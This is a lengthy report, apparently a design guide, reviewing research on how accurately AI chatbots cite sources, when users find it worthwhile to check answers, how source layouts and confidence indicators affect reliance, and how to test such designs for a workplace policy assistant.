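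A citation can represent its source accurately even when the source is a poor one. Seo and colleagues judged that 27% of citations were to a kind of source unsuited to the question, such as a personal blog for a medical one. Only 8% of the sources cited by OpenAI's GPT-5 were unsuitable, but it misrepresented its sources in 42% of citations. Anthropic's Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in only 12% of citations, but 30% of its sources were unsuitable. Models from the same company had similar patterns of error, and the researchers suspect that their search systems are the cause.

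Letting a model search more doesn't necessarily make its citations more accurate. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their search tools before writing. With two uses, about 80% of citations supported their claims for both models. With 150, only 58% did for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The low figures may understate accuracy, because the researchers' software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation was not meant to support. But the software applied this rule regardless of how many searches were allowed, so the rule does not obviously explain the fall.

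The number of citations in an answer is also a weak indicator of its quality. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no clear relationship between how often six models cited sources and how often they were right. GPT-5, for example, had the second-highest citation rate but ranked fifth in accuracy. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, however.

An assistant can become more accurate and harder to check at the same time. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports Oumi's results for 4,326 searches before and after Google upgraded the model behind its AI Overviews. The share of correct answers rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026. But among the correct answers, the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

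Google objected that the test questions came from its rival OpenAI, contained errors and did not resemble real searches. Another weakness is that Oumi compared each claim only with the excerpts that the links pointed to, so a claim counted as unsupported if the supporting sentence was elsewhere on the page. That could inflate both figures, but it would explain the rise only if Google had also changed how it chose excerpts.

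### Errors in the audit

People are too slow to check hundreds of thousands of citations, so all these recent audits except the EBU's used AI models as judges. These judges also make mistakes. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared theirs with human annotators on 100 decisions about whether a source supported a statement, the correlation was 0.62, which they call moderate. Seo and colleagues report closer agreement, between 0.79 and 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *OpenBioRQ*, one AI judge classified 15.9% of the citations as leading to the wrong paper, while another classified 10.6% that way.

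The judge's mistakes matter more as citations improve. Suppose a policy assistant produces 1,000 citations, 60 of them bad. The judge rejects 90% of the bad ones, or 54, but also 5% of the 940 good ones, or 47. The measured failure rate is then 10.1% instead of the true 6%, and nearly half of the rejected citations are good. Someone in the personnel office therefore has to read samples of both the citations the judge passed and those it rejected.

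The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that software could find no source for 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models. A reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of the failures. The re-examination traced the supposedly missing references in the survey papers' source files, found errors in the audit software, and concluded that the 17% figure did not hold.

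Automatic checks can still be useful before an answer reaches the user. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026) tested six recent AI systems on whether earlier papers had already studied a research question. The systems claimed 38 times that a paper they had been given was a near match for the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones. The sample is small, but the policy assistant might be able to remove most bad citations by checking each one again, though it would also lose some good ones.

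### When checking is worth the time

Even after such a filter, some errors will reach the employee, and she has to decide which answers to check. The rule derived from Liao's model assumed that a check always settles the matter. In practice people miss errors, so the calculation needs another factor. Checking pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of checking.

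Suppose the policy assistant is wrong 3% of the time, the employee catches 80% of errors when she checks, and each uncaught error causes 50 minutes of rework. A check then saves her an average of 0.03 × 0.8 × 50 = 1.2 minutes of rework, so a one-minute check is worthwhile but a three-minute check is not. A three-minute check would be worthwhile only if each uncaught error caused more than 125 minutes of rework, or if the assistant were wrong more than 7.5% of the time.

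So an employee who skips a three-minute search through the leave policy isn't necessarily careless. A direct link to the paragraph could cut the search to one minute, but the chance of catching the error matters just as much. If a new display lowered that chance from 80% to 40%, the average time saved would fall to 0.6 minutes, and even the one-minute check would no longer be worthwhile.

The calculation also changes when many people ask the same question. If 200 employees ask about carried-over leave, one check by the personnel office could save 200 × 1.2 minutes, or four hours, as long as the assistant then gives everyone the approved answer. That check would be worth an hour of the office's time, though no single employee would spend that long on it.

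Research supports the idea that time is a large part of the burden of checking. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers and engineers to revise AI-written text about scientific papers, with a guideline of 20 minutes per task. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Minutes are worth more to someone with a deadline, so the same check is a greater burden.

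Employees can apply the rule only roughly because they don't know the error rate or their own chance of catching a mistake. A designer who has audit results and has timed how long checking takes can apply it more precisely and use it to compare ways of displaying sources.

### Where to put the sources

Most chatbots display references in more than one way. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined 1,517 references that nine systems gave in answer to 30 questions in July 2025. All nine systems put references in the text. Six also used a sidebar, five used a list at the foot of the answer, and seven showed a preview when the user held the mouse over a reference. Only three let users highlight text. The number of references ranged from about two per answer for DeepSeek to ten for Claude.

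The researchers then asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from these systems, without mentioning the references. The students hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references on every system and clicked on even fewer. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 on a five-point scale, even for some systems with less accurate references.

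Students whose task was to judge accuracy made surprisingly little use of the sources, but there were only 12 of them, and some may have already known the answers. The study can't show which layout is best, because the systems differed in their answers and sources as well as their layouts.

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, solved that problem by changing only the layout. They had 394 US participants use a chatbot to research a disputed question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. Some saw no sources. The others saw sources with the same details in one of these layouts:

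- a list that stayed closed until the user opened it
- a card that appeared when the user held the mouse over a citation
- a full list below the answer
- a sidebar that placed each source next to the sentence citing it

People hovered over sources far more often in the visible layouts, about 27 times with the list below the answer and 24 with the sidebar, compared with 5 for the cards and 4 for the closed list. Some of those hovers may have been accidental, since a mouse crosses a large card more easily than a small citation number.

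Clicks were rare in every version. The closed list had the most, at 0.85 per person, and the hover cards had the fewest, at 0.32. People with hover cards may have checked just as much without clicking, since each card showed the source's title, site and a snippet of text, which may have been all they wanted. For the policy assistant, a preview that contained the sentence about written approval would make a click unnecessary, so a company that counted only clicks would miss the preview's benefit.

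The sidebar may also have made the chatbot more persuasive, since it was the only layout that clearly increased people's shift towards agreement with the proposition they were researching. He and Liu tested many outcomes, so this result needs repeating before a designer acts on it. They also report that the sidebar and the visible list reduced how much people felt they had learned, but those estimates are for an answer with no citations. Based on the published coefficients, the sidebar's effect on perceived learning becomes positive at about 24 citations. The experiment did not measure whether people noticed errors.

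### Marking quotations that don't match

A designer can also do part of the checking in advance and show the result on screen. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tried this with 26 creative professionals, including writers and film-makers, who were developing stories about climate change. Their assistant supported its suggestions with quotations from research documents. One version showed the quotations as plain text with numbered links to the documents. The other added coloured underlines, and users could click a quotation to open the document at the quoted passage.

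The software chose the colour of each underline through a simple comparison of words. The underline was green if the source contained the quotation or something very close to it, yellow if the match was looser, and red if they shared only a few keywords. The colours don't depend on the model's own confidence, so they avoid the problem of high confidence in a wrong answer.

The method underlined 84 of 1,340 quotations in yellow or red, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 79 of the 84 were wrong. The model had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. The researchers did not report checking the quotations underlined in green, so it is unclear how many errors the method missed.

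The effect on users is harder to interpret. People hovered over citations an average of 21.4 times in the coloured version and 3.5 times in the plain one, but 525 of the 555 hovers in the coloured version were on the underlines, which the plain version did not have. Only 30 were on the numbered links, compared with about 90 in the plain version. People opened source documents 2.6 times instead of 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds of underline, the yellow and red ones, which marked doubtful quotations, received 3.2 hovers each and the green ones 0.9. This suggests that the colours directed attention to the right places.

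Trust in the system rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. The study did not record whether people removed the false quotations from their work, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was justified. It probably was if they removed them, but not if they only felt reassured by seeing so much green.

In the policy assistant, a green underline would confirm that section 4 contains the words "up to five days", but the employee might think the colour means she can stop reading before the approval requirement.

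### Evidence for every claim

PaperTrail, an interface built by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, is the one most directly aimed at omissions. It splits both the AI's answer and the source papers into separate claims and matches them. When a user selects a claim in the answer, the matching claim in the paper appears beside it with its evidence. Red cards list relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. In the policy assistant, such a card could show the employee, "Not in the answer: your manager must approve this in writing."

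Each of the 26 participants revised one AI-written draft with PaperTrail and another with a simpler interface that showed the source passage when they clicked on a sentence. The simpler interface was already better than a link to a whole document.

| Average score | Source passages | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to the AI's draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
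| Confidence in their own work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of using the interface | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly, but people kept about as much of the AI's text as before. People who trusted the AI more edited less when they used the simpler interface, but trust scores no longer predicted how much people edited when they used PaperTrail.

Several things may explain why the doubt did not lead to more editing. PaperTrail was unfamiliar and slow to respond, and one participant complained that it looked cluttered on a small laptop. The drafts were about Mars missions, which few participants knew well, and the participants had no stake in the result. One said they did not fully believe the AI but thought it was close enough for the task. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, mainly for rushing, entering nonsense or having technical delays, which left a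 small sample of 26.

The measure of reliance is also rough. It counts how many words people changed, so someone who corrected one crucial number would appear to rely on the AI almost completely, while someone who rewrote true sentences in her own style would appear sceptical. In the study, PaperTrail did not clearly change how much people edited, but we can't tell from this whether they fixed more errors.

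The display can also be wrong. In tests on two collections of scientific text, the software's claim extractor recovered 62% and 88% of the reference claims. Some of the apparent misses may be due to errors in the reference lists, but an employee could not assume an answer was complete just because the display listed no omissions.

### Full documents, passages and explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recorded how long people took to check an answer and whether they judged it correctly, which lets us apply the rule about checking. Each of the 162 US participants judged 15 short answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, using the full article, three retrieved passages or an AI explanation. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

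The groups judged 86%, 83% and 81% of the answers correctly, and those differences could be due to chance. But the averages hide a large difference in the kind of mistake people made. The study reports how often people accepted answers and how often they judged correctly. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, those two figures imply the following rates:

| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
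|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 40% |

People with explanations were fast because they accepted nearly everything. They also trusted the AI more, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among people with the full article and 4.3 among those with the passages. Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer and had told participants that a different AI would check it.

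We can replace the invented 80% in the earlier example with these rates, still assuming that 3% of answers contain an error and that each error wastes 50 minutes. A check then saves an average of about 40 seconds with passages, 20 with the full article and 11 with an explanation, after subtracting the time spent checking. Explanations are the quickest to read but save the least time, because they so often fail to expose the error.

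This calculation leaves out the time spent on false alarms. People who saw the passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, perhaps because they could not find the evidence in three paragraphs. If 97% of answers are right, 1,000 checks would raise about 150 false alarms and catch 24 of the 30 errors. Checking with passages would then waste time overall if following up a false alarm took more than about four minutes. Employees who rarely met an error would probably raise fewer false alarms than the participants, who met one in almost every third answer, but they might also catch fewer errors.

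The researchers excluded responses from people who had not opened the evidence, so the results show only how well each kind of evidence works once someone looks at it. Employees would see a passage printed under the answer without clicking a link, but this comparison could not measure that advantage over a linked document.

Short evidence worked best for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people judged more accurately with the full article than with explanations. They also seemed to judge more accurately with the full article than with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. A summary may draw on more than three paragraphs of the article.

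The software looked for paragraphs that shared words with the AI's answer, which makes omissions particularly hard to spot. An answer containing "five days" and "end of March" would bring up the paragraph with those words, but if the answer doesn't mention managers or approval, nothing in it would lead the software to a separate paragraph on that subject. The policy assistant would do better to show all of section 4 and highlight the sentence it used, so that the employee can see the conditions around it.

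## Showing how sure the system is

The employee still has to decide whether to read section 4 of the leave policy, even when it is open beside the answer. She can't check everything the assistant writes, so knowing which answers are doubtful would help her. For this purpose, designers add confidence indicators, which are labels, numbers, colours or phrases that show how sure the system is.

### Forms of indicator and sources of the estimate

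| Form | What the policy assistant might show |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "85% sure" under the answer |
| Label | "Low confidence" under the answer |
| Highlighted words | "ten days" shaded red |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but it seems that you can carry over five days" |

A system could calculate the same "85%" in several ways. The method that needs the least computation uses probabilities that the language model already produces. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) scores each word by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the model writes "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The cube root of their product is 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 29%.

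That figure measures how predictable the word is, not how likely the claim is to be true. The policy assistant could write "five days", "up to five days" or "a maximum of five days". The model divides the probability among these wordings, so each could look doubtful even though all are right. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues on AI-written code, in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the code to which the model gave a low probability.

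The software can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase. This works with any model, but Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that such statements are less accurate than confidence calculated from the model's probabilities. For short answers, they combined the two methods by prompting the model to label its answer true or false and using the probability it assigned to "true" as the measure of confidence.

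Another method is to ask the same question several times. If the policy assistant answers "five days" in seven of ten attempts and "ten days" in the other three, agreement is 70%. Comparing meanings instead of exact words keeps different wordings of the same answer from counting as disagreement. But the answers can all agree and still be wrong, for example if the assistant has only last year's policy.

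The software can also compare sources. If the leave policy and the employee's contract both give five days, that agreement is some evidence for the answer, unless the figure in one was copied from the other.

All of these estimates can fail to show that the answer omits the approval requirement. Every word of "you can carry over up to five days" may have a high probability, ten repeated answers may all leave the condition out, and highlighting can only mark words that are in the answer.

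### Calibrated and informative estimates

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers marked 85% sure, about 85 should be right. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident.

The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by confidence, calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose the assistant marks 60 answers 95% sure, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 answers 60% sure, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gap is 10 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

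A well-calibrated indicator can still fail to show which answers to check. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong, and marks every one 97% sure. Its calibration is perfect, but the employee can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Now suppose it marks 900 answers 99% sure, of which 9 are wrong, and 100 answers 79% sure, of which 21 are wrong. Calibration is still perfect, but the employee can now find most of the errors by checking only those 100 answers.

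Showing how sure the system is can save staff time by letting them check only the doubtful answers. As in the earlier rule about checking, suppose a check takes three minutes and has an 80% chance of catching an error, and each missed error takes 50 minutes to rework. Checking an average answer saves only 1.2 minutes of rework, so it isn't worthwhile. Checking an answer marked 79% sure saves 0.21 × 0.8 × 50 = 8.4 minutes, while checking one marked 99% sure saves 0.4 minutes. Staff who checked only the 100 answers marked 79% sure would spend 300 minutes checking and save 840 minutes of rework.

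If the assistant instead put the lower mark on 100 answers at random, about three of them would be wrong, and staff would spend the same 300 minutes to save 120. An indicator can help users choose which answers to check only if answers with the lower mark are more likely to be wrong.

Researchers often measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUC of 0.5, and the assistant with two marks would score about 0.81.

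*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models of the time were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, although the format of the question mattered. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on trivia. People who read only the models' explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about errors that their ordinary text did not convey.

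To test whether wording could convey how sure a model is, Steyvers and colleagues showed another 179 people answers that used "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The phrases strongly affected how likely people thought each answer was to be right. But the researchers had varied the phrases without regard to the model's actual confidence, and people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.57 with only the phrase and answer, and 0.54 with a long explanation.

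The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read the models' ordinary explanations. Phrases that didn't match the model's confidence were misleading.

Recognising doubtful answers did not help people choose better ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and these were no more accurate when the phrase matched the model's confidence. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had only their own knowledge to rely on, and most knew little about the subjects. An employee who doubts an answer about leave is better placed if they can open the policy and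 check.

### What users think "confidence" means

She also has to understand the indicator. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight US chatbot users aged 16 to 29 in March 2025 and showed them mock-ups of confidence indicators. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confident" meant. This table gives four of their interpretations, applied to the policy assistant, and a likely consequence of each.

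| What "85% confident" might mean to the employee | What she might then do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if several days of holiday are at stake |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Assume the inaccurate part is a minor detail |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | Assume the policy contains the figure of five days |
| The assistant has already checked the answer | Skip the check |

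The last interpretation is the most dangerous, because users would rely on the indicator instead of checking the answer themselves. One interviewee thought a very confident chatbot must have verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Another used the indicator as designers intend, to decide "how much research I should put in myself". Several people switched between interpretations during a single interview.

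Most of the eight young people preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, though some objected that a percentage doesn't show how the system calculated it. They also wanted sources, to see what the confidence was based on. Eight people are too few to show how common each interpretation of a percentage is, but the company could rule out some interpretations by measuring how often these answers are right and then writing, for example, "About 85 in 100 answers marked like this are right".

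### How much an indicator sways people

Warren and colleagues followed the interviews with an experiment on 5,151 US adults in June 2025. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about caring for a snake plant, calculating a block's acceleration or taking a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. For instance, the wrong plant advice was to water the snake plant every day.

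The screenshot had six versions. One had no indicator. Three showed high or low confidence with a label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). The other two showed source icons, either alone or with confident or doubtful wording in the answer.

People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy on a five-point scale and low-confidence ones 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence shown influenced their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The effect of confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

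The researchers assigned confidence independently of correctness, so the experiment measures how much confidence indicators sway people but can't show whether an accurate indicator would calibrate their trust. As a rough guess, if the effects of confidence and correctness add together, an indicator that was always accurate would widen the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers from about 0.15 to 0.31 points, which is still small on a five-point scale.

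This guess probably understates what an indicator could do in practice, because participants saw only screenshots. They couldn't open a source or run a search, and they had no decision to make. The experiment therefore couldn't measure any benefit that comes from prompting people to check.

The form of the indicator made little difference to trust. Trust was highest with plain labels and lowest with percentages, even though the interviewees preferred numbers. The comparison is uneven, however, since "30%" may sound worse than "low confidence".

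Once participants learned whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed significantly between the six versions. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Warren and colleagues found that a confident wrong answer reduced trust in the chatbot more than a hesitant one did. The larger drop is presumably due in part to trust starting higher.

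The fact that the effect disappeared shouldn't reassure the company much, because the employee doesn't get a second screen with the correct answer. She plans her holiday based on her first impression.

### Hedged wording

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedging with 404 people in September 2023. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half of the time. For two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could search the web before deciding, and the AI's answers contained links.

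| Version | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges clearly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges seemed to have weaker effects in the same direction, but those could be due to chance. According to a further analysis, accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers.

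A random hedge doesn't show which answers are wrong, so the hedges probably helped by making people check, which let them tell right answers from wrong ones. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for about 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. However, they were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (74%) as on answers with one (76%). The hedges seem to have made them more careful about the system as a whole, much as a successful general warning would.

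Hedging did not clearly change how often people opened the AI's links. In this experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were no more accurate than people with no AI. First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, so they could discourage people from using an assistant that is usually right.

Hedging some answers may also have the side effect of making people more likely to agree with the rest. People who saw impersonal hedges on some answers agreed with 85% of the answers that had none, compared with 81% among people who never saw hedges. They may have taken the absence of a hedge as reassurance. The difference is small, and the two figures come from separate statistical models, so this is only a possibility for the company to test.

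The exact phrase also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time with "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences could easily be due to chance. Even so, designers shouldn't assume that phrases that look like synonyms are interchangeable.

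"I'm not sure" was also the chat models' most common expression of doubt in that study. If a model used the phrase before many correct answers, people might reject most of those answers. But in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers, perhaps because a full explanation with links followed the hedge.

### Coloured figures in search results

A system can highlight a particular number it is unsure of instead of casting doubt on a whole answer. Spatharioti and colleagues tested this with people choosing between pairs of vehicles for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length.

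Their first experiment, in 2023, showed why people might need to see how sure the system is. Among 90 people, those using an AI search tool took about half as long as those using ordinary search, and were about as accurate on easy comparisons. But for one vehicle, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. On the comparison that included this vehicle, 47% of the people using AI chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again. The policy assistant would make a similar mistake if it gave a part-time employee the limit for full-time staff.

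In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool for two easy comparisons and a hard one. One group saw no colours, another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable measurements in green. On the hard comparison, 26% of people with no colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was high in every group, so there is no sign that the colours made people reject correct figures.

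The colours increased checking most when the answer was wrong. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 with colours asked a useful follow-up question on the easy comparison, and 15 of 31 did so on the hard one. Without colours, 2 of 19 did so on each comparison. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly between the groups.

However, the researchers made conditions nearly ideal. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard comparison, so red usually marked a real error and a second query produced the right figure. A policy assistant that wrongly writes "ten days" might repeat it when the employee asks again, and might give it a high probability both times. The experiment shows that people can make good use of an accurate signal, but it provides little evidence of how often word probabilities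 are accurate signals.

Highlighting did less to improve appropriate reliance in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. This may also be because they asked participants not to consult outside sources, which limited how participants could act on the colours. Highlighting lowered trust in Li and Aral's study, but they didn't measure whether people made better decisions.

### Different levels of detail

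Villavicencio and colleagues compared indicators of how sure the AI was about whole answers, reasoning steps and single words. Their 192 US participants, most of them graduates, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answered half of them correctly, and participants could open its links or search the web.

One group saw no indicator. Another saw a bar with one uncertainty figure for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure. The last group saw uncertain words shaded red, darker for greater uncertainty.

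| Indicator | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Diagram of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Shading words had the same effect as the reassuring badge in the earlier invented example. People accepted both right and wrong answers about six percentage points more often, so the gap between the two hardly changed. The overall rise in agreement was statistically significant. Agreement may have risen because most words in a fluent answer are predictable, so most of the text stays unshaded and may look approved.

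The smaller gap with the bar could be due to chance. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences, but the bar and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

The diagram also reduced checking. People who saw it scored 0.32 on the study's measure of link use, compared with 0.56 for people with no indicator. They also searched the web less (0.25 compared with 0.34), but didn't agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself, which resembles the interviewee's belief that a confident chatbot had already verified its answer. Neither the bar nor the shading clearly changed how often people opened links or searched.

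The remaining searches were better directed. With the diagram, people searched for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, while people without an indicator showed no significant difference. The paper reports a similar pattern for links, 20% for wrong answers and 12% for right ones. These figures can't average to the overall 0.32, so at least one of the link results needs correcting or explaining.

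Better-directed searches still didn't lead to more correct answers, perhaps because the questions were hard. One participant who reported checking carefully and felt very confident got only half the questions right. The same indicator might help more with a question about leave that one paragraph can answer.

It is also hard to say how much of the difference between the groups comes from the level of detail, because the shading used word probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used figures that the model generated as text. The three also looked completely different on screen. The researchers wanted to reflect what current systems would show, so they did not select answers for accurate uncertainty estimates. Some participants noticed that the figures didn't always match the quality of the answers.

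### Choosing an indicator for the policy assistant

The red figures in the vehicle experiment are the best evidence that an indicator can direct checking to wrong answers. In that experiment, the colour was accurate and people could get a better answer. The reasoning diagram may have directed web searches in the same way, but it reduced checking overall and didn't improve decisions. First-person hedges prompted useful checking even when they were random, but they made people less willing to use the system. In Warren's experiment, low-confidence labels and percentages only made every answer seem less accurate. Red shading across a whole answer didn't make people more cautious.

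Before choosing how to display its estimate, the company should therefore test whether the estimate separates right answers from wrong ones on real questions about leave and pay. If the estimate has an AUC near 0.5, staff who follow an indicator based on it will check answers more or less at random, and the company would do better to show the source paragraph without an indicator.

If the estimate is informative, the company could mark only the doubtful figures and put the relevant paragraph beside them. Green marks probably add little, since red alone helped people in the vehicle experiment about as much as both colours. A green "five days" could also give false reassurance.

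## Testing whether a design improves users' judgement

The company has shortlisted links, quoted passages and perhaps a mark on doubtful figures for the policy assistant. Published experiments suggest which of these might help, but they involved different users, questions and kinds of error. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) draw on Microsoft's work on its own products. They call it essential to test such features with users, because a feature meant to reduce overreliance can increase it.

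Microsoft's framework on overreliance lists several ways to assess a design. In a heuristic evaluation, specialists compare the screens with a list of design principles. In a cognitive walkthrough, they go through a task and ask at each step whether a user would know what to do. Both are cheap, and either might reveal that few people would notice the link to section 4. To find out whether people who notice it make better decisions, the company has to watch them decide. For sources and explanations, Microsoft recommends usability tests that record task accuracy, time on task and satisfaction. Accuracy matters most here, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether people are accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones.

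### A test before release

A test of the policy assistant could run as follows:

1. Collect questions that staff have really asked, and have the personnel office write the correct answer to each.
2. Save the assistant's own answers and sort them into right and wrong. Report the share of wrong answers in the test alongside the assistant's real error rate.
3. Assign staff at random to a version with the new feature or one without it, and show both groups the same saved answers.
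4. Where an employee might already have a view, ask for her own answer before she sees the assistant's.
5. Record the answer she finally settles on, since someone who rejects "ten days" may still be wrong.
6. Log which sources she opens, how long she spends on them and whether she searches elsewhere.

A model's output can be partly right, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, so the personnel office should decide in advance how to score such answers. For this test, an answer that gives the five days but leaves out the manager's approval should count as wrong. Errors the assistant has actually made are better test material than invented ones, which may be easier or harder to spot. If there are too few, red teaming can supply more.

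Asking participants for a first answer, the fourth step, is itself a form of friction, so the company could ask only half of them and see whether the other half behave differently. A fall in logged clicks may mean that a passage printed under the answer made checking easier, or that nobody checked.

It is better to test with many questions than to put the same five to many people. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, review how to test job candidates who may use an AI assistant. They cite older research showing that people's scores on practical tests depend heavily on which tasks they get. They also recommend repeating part of the groundwork whenever the AI model changes, which applies to the policy assistant too.

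A test can also compare a display with a different way of making decisions. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge a case separately and a second person breaks any tie. When the researchers recombined existing judgements in this way, the procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The company could test whether sending disagreements to the personnel office works better than any of the displays.

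### Three designs, 200 answers each

Suppose the company tests three versions with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an employee can carry over five days without asking anyone. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. Design A shows only the answer, B adds links, and C adds quoted passages from the policy. Staff see 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones in each version. All the numbers are invented.

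| | A: plain answer | B: links | C: quoted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 144 of 160 (90%) | 152 of 160 (95%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 of 40 (70%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct decisions | 156 of 200 (78%) | 162 of 200 (81%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.53 |

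C is clearly better than A, since its users accept just as many right answers and far fewer wrong ones. B is harder to judge because the result depends on the measure. A team that tracked only overreliance would reject B because its users accept two more wrong answers than A's, while a team that tracked correct decisions would adopt it and one that tracked the gap would see no difference.

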